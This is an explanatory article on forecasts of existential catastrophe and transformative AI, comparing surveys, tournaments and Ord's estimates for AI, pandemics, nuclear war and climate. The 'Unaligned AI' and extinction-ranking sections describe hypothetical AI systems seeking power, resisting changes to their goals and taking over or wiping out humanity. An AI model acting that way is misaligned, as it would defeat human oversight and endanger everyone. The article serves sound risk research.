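# How likely are existential catastrophe and transformative technology in the coming decades?

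## What does a probability of existential catastrophe mean?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. The possible causes that researchers discuss most often include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 2000s, philosophers, forecasters and survey organisations have published probabilities of such a catastrophe and estimates of when the technologies that could cause one will arrive. The probabilities for this century range from about 1% to well over 10%.

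These estimates vary partly because people disagree about the world and partly because the figures describe different events, cover different periods or rest on different assumptions. For example, the same person could consistently give a 2% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk about his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's entire potential as existential risks. Examples of the latter would be a collapse that leaves a few thousand survivors who can never rebuild, or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole.

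The best-known survey question on AI falls between the two terms. AI Impacts, a research project, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 round asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It is a mistake to shorten this to "a 5% chance of extinction", because a respondent may think most of the danger lies in disempowerment.

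Smaller changes of wording matter too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods covers four versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, which asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its median should have been lower, if anything.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity survives. Several studies set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, or about 800 million people today. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of accurate forecasts) in the tournament gave about a 9% chance of a catastrophe of at least this size by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction.

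Other studies set the threshold far lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, and a "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), covered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.3%, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. The two panels consist of different people, but the second threshold also requires about 800 times as many deaths. Covid-19 falls between the two thresholds. Ord puts its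 death toll at more than 25 million, about 0.3% of humanity, and does not regard it as an existential risk.

### Transformative AI, HLMI and AGI

Forecasts of technology depend on definitions in the same way. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the AI's effect on the world but not its capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that LEAP's median expert expects AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is a less demanding standard than the industrial revolution. A forecaster who defined transformative AI by that standard could report a date of 2040 or earlier, while the same panel's median year for human-level AI, strictly defined, is 2050.

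AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The forecast dates were much later than those for HLMI, though one might expect them to be close because an occupation consists of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, put the 50% date at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, which adds that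 the researchers behind the survey cannot fully explain the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that others have cited the HLMI figures far more widely than those for all occupations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each study here defines it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding standard. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and below a set cost. The median expert forecast for such a system was 2050. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a looser definition, under which AGI performs a wide range of intellectual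 tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The poll is small, and its respondents are not the LEAP panel that gave the 2050 median, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

### Probability as a degree of belief

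A probability of existential catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Nobody can derive it from observed frequencies, as an insurer can for house fires, because humanity has not gone extinct before and the twenty-first century cannot be rerun many times. Someone who gives 10% is as confident that the catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the one black ball at random from a bag of ten.

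People who give these estimates often acknowledge how rough they are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. In the same interview he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Ord usually rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten.

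A degree of belief can change because the world has changed or because the forecaster has learned something, so a lower estimate than last year's doesn't prove that anyone has made the world safer. Ord gives an example of each from climate change. Humanity's response to the threat has put emissions on a lower path than business as usual, which reduced the risk itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The climate's actual sensitivity hadn't changed, but scientists had learned that the most extreme values were less likely than they had feared.

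Degrees of belief can still be better or worse, and forecasters measure this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that does not happen scores 0.01. A lower average over many questions indicates better forecasts.

Forecasts of extinction are hard to score in this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If a decade passes without it, that does little to show whether a forecast of 1% or 10% was better, since both forecasters thought survival was more likely. Researchers can only score the same people on other questions, such as elections or AI benchmarks, and then judge how far that skill carries over.

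### Converting a risk into an annual risk

Estimates that cover different periods become easier to compare as annual risks. The annual risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Suppose that it has the same value r every year. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through n years with probability (1 − r)^n. If p is the risk over the whole period, (1 − r)^n must equal 1 − p, and so:

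r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century, or a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding one. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, so the annual risk is about 0.18% if it is constant. The table adds two other cases and shows the total risk if each annual rate held for a hundred years.

| Estimate | Annual risk | Risk over 100 years at that rate |
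|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 over 100 years | 0.18% | 16.7% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 65% |
| 1% over 78 years | 0.013% | 1.3% |

The 10% case corresponds to Hinton's figure, and the 1% case to the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction between 2022 and 2100. Hinton's figure is ten times the superforecasters' as published, but about 80 times as high when both are converted to annual probabilities.

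### Why the annual risk is rarely constant

A constant rate is a sensible assumption for asteroid impacts, because the number of asteroids near the Earth's orbit hardly changes within a century, but it is often wrong for risks from new technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he also said the risk from today's models is low. These statements are consistent only if the annual risk starts well below 1.05%, the constant rate that would give 10% over a decade, and later rises above it. If the whole 10% fell within two years around the arrival of a much more capable system, the risk would be about 5.1% in each of those years and zero in the other eight.

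Some forecasters think that period is very close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks a few years later, and many researchers outside it dispute the premises.

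Humanity's long-term survival depends just as much on the risk in later centuries. A constant risk of 1 in 6 per century would leave humanity about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. But Ord describes a possible future condition, "existential security", in which humanity has reduced the risk and keeps it low. On this view, the present century is unusually dangerous, and nobody should assume that later centuries will carry the same risk.

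Group forecasts show much less of a peak. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. These figures imply an annual risk of roughly 0.07% until 2030, 0.09% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.06% after that. The calculation is rough because the median respondent may be a different person for each date. Pooling forecasts may also hide peaks. If one expert expects the dangerous years to come around 2030 and another around 2070, their combined forecast looks flat even though neither believes the risk is constant.

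### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate is the chance that something happens, all things considered. A conditional estimate assumes that something else is true first. "If AGI is built" and "if nothing is done" are common conditions, and quotations often drop them. For AGI the two kinds of estimate are related as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI)

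A person might give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and put the risk of existential catastrophe by then at 20% with AGI and 1% without it. Their unconditional estimate is then 8.6%, and they could truthfully quote either 20% or 8.6%. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability of existential catastrophe from AI, can mean either kind of estimate, and people often quote it without a date.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a conditional claim about superhuman AI built with present methods. A reader who fully accepted the claim, but thought there was a 50% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building such a system, would put the unconditional probability of catastrophe at about 50%.

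Survey questions can also contain conditions that go unnoticed. The ESPAI dates for HLMI are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, so they leave out futures in which a war or a pandemic halts research. LEAP's median year of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%.

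The conditions that matter most for policy are how people respond to the risk. In the study of 24 AI risks, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, but only five when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. LEAP's experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their probabilities of an AI catastrophe when asked to assume rapid progress. An unconditional probability already includes a guess about both mitigation and the pace of progress, so a low one may reflect confidence that governments and companies will act in time.

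### The median and the mean of a group

The median and the mean are two ways to reduce many people's answers to one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, almost entirely because of the person who answered 62%.

Real surveys have this shape. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Portfolio reports that a year later the figures were 10% and 18.3%. The median doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth, so a newspaper could have reported either a sharp or a slight rise in concern from the same data.

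The median describes the typical respondent, and a few extreme answers cannot change it much. The mean is a better guide for someone who has no idea which respondent is right and wants to weight them all equally. That person should take into account the quarter of researchers who in 2024 put the risk at 25% or more.

Some forecasting groups prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root. This gives a single high answer less influence than the ordinary mean does. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used it to combine answers of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%. The ordinary mean is 4.3% and the median is 2%.

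## Which catastrophes do experts consider most likely?

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire, reported in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The questionnaire asked for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. The table gives the medians for each cause.

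| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
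| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical way to build objects, including weapons, molecule by molecule. In 2008 it tied with AI as the top-ranked cause of extinction, but later lists give it much less weight. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, some teams mentioned tiny robots, but only as one way an advanced AI might kill people.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left blank answers out of the medians, which would make the medians too high if some respondents left a line blank because they thought the risk was zero. The format may also have raised the answers through unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than other experts are. The questionnaire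 had no line for climate change or asteroid impacts, but some respondents added these, along with a totalitarian world government.

### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

Toby Ord gave a fuller list in *The Precipice* in 2020. His figures are one person's judgement, and they refer to existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
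| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
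| All natural risks (excluding pandemics) | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, accounts for more than half of the total. Nanotechnology is now grouped under "other risks from human activity" with dystopian governments, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments.

Ord warns that the estimates in the table are meant "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in Aird, 2020), and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two is more likely. The risk from nuclear war would be between 0.03% and 0.3%, well below both.

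AI also ranks first or joint first in the 2008 survey, but Ord and the survey are not independent sources. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that published the survey, and Aird warns that many people who make such estimates have seen each other's figures and discussed them at length.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord is concerned mainly because biotechnology spreads quickly. New techniques soon become cheap and simple enough for less skilled people to use. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will try grows as more people become able to. He also worries about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible to study it. He thinks pathogens have escaped from laboratories far more often than people realise.

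James Fodor, in a 2020 essay responding to the book, put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic over the next century at 0.0002%. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times as high. Fodor multiplied the probabilities of five conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible (1%).
- Scientists become able to make it within the century (10%).
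- Somebody makes it and releases it (20%).
- Public health measures fail in every major country (10%).
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10%).

Fodor's low figure for the first condition is based on how many people such a disease would have to kill. The deadliest disease that passes readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills around 90% of those who catch it. If about 7,000 survivors could sustain the species, extinction would require the death of more than 99.9999% of humanity. He points out that European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed up to half the population in some places. He also doubts that one pathogen could combine extreme lethality with the long incubation period it would need to spread unnoticed. Anyone who designed such a pathogen would have to test it on many people without the authorities finding out.

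Even so, the first condition explains only part of the disagreement. Someone who put the chance that such a pathogen is possible at 50% and accepted Fodor's other four figures would get 0.01%, still less than 1/300 of Ord's estimate. Definitions explain some of the remaining gap, because Fodor estimated only extinction, while Ord also counted catastrophes that leave survivors who never rebuild. But this difference can account for a gap this large only if Ord expects nearly all the catastrophes to leave such survivors.

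The two also disagree about how much explanation an estimate needs. Ord writes that his figures draw on more than the arguments in his book. Fodor objects that this makes them impossible to check, though he adds that readers shouldn't take his own figures very seriously either. *Exaggerating the risks*, a later series of critical essays, also concludes that Ord provides too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30. It makes the same criticism of a much lower estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who, according to Aird's database, put the risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% over a century.

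In February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed and found reasons for both more and less concern about pandemics. Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, and Britain and the United States had then spent disappointingly little on preparing for future pandemics. Language models could also make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer a pathogen. But scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord also saw promise in cleaner indoor air and in metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone falls ill.

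### Unaligned AI

Ord argues that humans dominate other species because of their mental abilities, so an AI system that surpassed people in almost every domain could end up in control of humanity's future. Researchers don't yet know how to give such a system human values. If it worked to maximise some reward, it would have reasons to acquire resources and to resist anyone who tried to change its goals.

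Fodor's estimate is 0.05%, two hundred times lower. He gave a 50% chance that someone develops AI able to outperform people at essentially everything within the century. He put each of three further conditions at 10%: that the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a motive to do so, and that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. His main objection is that power depends on more than intelligence. He argues that individual human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. He also doesn't accept that an advanced AI must be a reward maximiser. Its goals might also change over time, in which case its rule need not be permanent.

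The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with his own figures for the same steps. He estimated about a 1% chance of a takeover by a single AI system and about 8% for many systems acting together, which is close to Ord's estimate. Shah was almost certain that an AI which had subjugated humanity would stay in control, whereas Fodor gave this only a 10% chance. The expected date of advanced AI matters much less to the dispute, since raising Fodor's first figure from 50% to 80% would increase his result only to 0.08%.

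By 2024, Ord was unsure whether AI risk had risen or fallen overall. The leading systems of 2019 were game-playing agents with no information about human values. Language models had since been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including moral judgements, so the problem had become how to align them with those values. These models were not inherently agents, which weakened the case for the scenario that *The Precipice* concentrates on, but Ord expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so. He also thought that competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk, while governments' sudden interest had reduced it.

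### Nuclear war, climate change and natural risks

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low because he knows of no scientific account of how an all-out war with existing arsenals would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. Larger arsenals would weaken this argument, and by 2024 he thought that arsenals were likely to grow and that nuclear risk had risen. New START, the last major arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to war. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of philanthropic and other funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

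Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen because the most extreme warming now looked less likely. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only cases in which climate change is itself the existential catastrophe. Climate change could also increase other risks by straining relations between countries and taking up effort that could go elsewhere. In an interview that Aird includes in the database, Ord guessed that total existential risk would be between 0.1 and 1 percentage points lower in a century without climate change. The indirect effect could therefore be up to ten times as large as the direct one.

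Ord's figures for natural risks are the lowest because humanity has survived them for so long. He classes "naturally" arising pandemics separately, since air travel and other changes in society have altered how diseases start and spread.

He did not publish new numbers in 2024, because none of the risks had moved far enough to change his rounded figures.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The XPT collected forecasts from 169 people under the same rules between June and October 2022, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, though few changed their minds. They also wrote explanations of their forecasts and could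 win prizes for good ones.

Nobody can check forecasts for dates after 2030 for years, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. The tournament used the usual threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, and defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, because funders feared that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas.

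The totals in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The nuclear experts' median for a catastrophe comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), and their figure for extinction comes from a reader's comment on the announcement. Each group of experts rated the risk in its own field.

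| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
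| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

Ord's column covers a longer period and a wider set of outcomes, so some of his figures should be higher. But the gap varies widely by risk. His estimate is only 1.4 times the superforecasters' extinction figure for nuclear war, but 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pandemics.

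Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as the greatest risk, followed by nuclear war and then natural risks. Hadshar writes that they also agree on the ratios between these risks, but in her figures AI is about five times as great a risk as nuclear war for the superforecasters and a hundred times for Ord. They disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics pose the greater risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction, while Ord considers engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

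The superforecasters' low figure for AI partly reflects doubt that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times the superforecasters' median, down from about nine times.

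The experts may not represent their professions well. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The expert groups were also small, with 30 people answering the AI catastrophe question and 12 the nuclear one. The choice of experts may matter a lot, since LEAP's median for an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 was 5%, compared with 12% in the XPT.

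### Why extinction and mass death rank differently

The superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Respondents to the 2008 survey also considered nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a billion people, by a factor of two, and AI five times as likely to kill everyone.

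Dividing the extinction estimate by the mass-death estimate gives a rough measure of how often respondents expected a disaster to leave no survivors, or almost none.

| Cause | 2008 survey: extinction as a share of 1 billion dead | XPT superforecasters: extinction as a share of 10% dead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1.9% |
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 0.2% |

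A nuclear war would kill people mostly in and around targeted places and through the famine and disruption that followed. A pandemic needs contact between people to spread. Either could kill hundreds of millions and still miss remote populations. One XPT team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number around ten thousand. If even one isolated group of more than 5,000 people survived, the tournament would not count the catastrophe as extinction.

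Advanced AI might be different because it could deliberately pursue survivors or change the environment in ways that nobody could escape. One team suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures, and another suggested that it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Others replied that an AI would gain nothing by hunting down distant people who posed no threat, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons. This objection is a stronger argument against extinction than against existential catastrophe, because permanent AI control of the world would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived in the Sahara.

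The ranking also depends on the period. For 2030, the median nuclear expert gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe. For 2050 the order reversed, with 3.4% for nuclear weapons and 5% for AI. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war first at every date, but they rated it fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe for 2030 and less than twice as likely for 2100. Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, whereas most of the forecast danger from AI depends on systems that nobody had built in 2022.

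### Later forecasts of nuclear war

In a larger 2024 study of nuclear risk by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public. All the experts had at least five years' relevant experience, or two years' experience and a graduate degree. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

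Earlier surveys asked about other events, as the next table shows.

| Year and respondents | Event | Median | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 nuclear experts (XPT) | Death of at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
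| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

The XPT's death threshold was about 80 times as high as the one in the 2024 study, yet the experts' estimate of annual risk was only about half as large. The superforecasters' estimate was about 0.05% a year in both. Different people answered in different years, so this is weak evidence about the size of a likely war. The estimates may be this close because forecasters expect a nuclear war that kills 10 million people to escalate much further, or because they pay too little attention to the threshold.

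Participants considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that conflict and four others: the United States and China, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. The experts thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such a conflict only a 5% chance by 2030. Those who were more worried cited current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control, while others pointed to the long record of deterrence and expected most nuclear states to act rationally.

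### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Recent forecasts of biological risk concern much smaller disasters than Ord's. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also estimated how the risk would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

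*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if the models reached those levels. If the models had a 50% chance of reaching those levels, and the risk were 0.3% otherwise, the overall risk would be 0.9% a year.

Neither figure is an estimate of existential risk. By Ord's estimate of the death toll, Covid-19 killed about 250 times as many people as the study's threshold. The XPT threshold for a catastrophe is about 8,000 times the study's. The XPT superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of an engineered pandemic that meets the XPT threshold by 2100. This corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.01%, one-thirtieth of the experts' baseline for the smaller epidemic.

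*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* deals only with attacks by people acting alone. It uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgement. The model assumes that AI would increase the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and would help them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

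## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe from AI is?

In the XPT, only 30 AI experts estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' ESPAI survey covers a much larger group. Its median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In September 2026, several current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly gave higher estimates or shorter deadlines. Other researchers doubted that anyone can test such claims.

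### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys because they have published research, whatever their views or reputation. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal, JMLR. A year earlier it had invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. The longer list raised the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the NeurIPS and ICML respondents held very similar opinions to the full sample.

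AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' own summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had more respondents. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

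### What the survey asks about extinction

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Each version begins "What probability do you put on", names a cause, and then describes the outcome as extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version adds a limit of 100 years.

All respondents also answer a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. They assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows the 2023 answers.

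| Cause or condition in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The groups differ much less than their medians suggest. The median for loss of control is twice as high as the others, but many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few respondents can move the median between them. The shares who gave at least 10% for loss of control and for AI advances in general differ by only four percentage points.

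The means differ more, at 16.2% for the general question and 9% for the HLMI question. The HLMI mean is lower even though that question assumes that very advanced AI exists, which should raise the risk if anything. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may discourage people from giving any one of them a very high number. Some respondents may also have counted severe disempowerment as "on balance bad" and kept the worst category for extinction.

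In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who answered another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, for example by thinking that the public worries about the wrong dangers.

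AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent considered only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not. A prominent argument for extinction risk depends on AI systems seeking power, but this answer is still compatible with a 5% risk, because an outcome that a researcher thinks unlikely could still happen and lead to disaster.

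### What changed in 2024

The survey's fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The median answer was 10%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. In Portfolio's figures for the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, which fits the median and the upper quartile of 25%.

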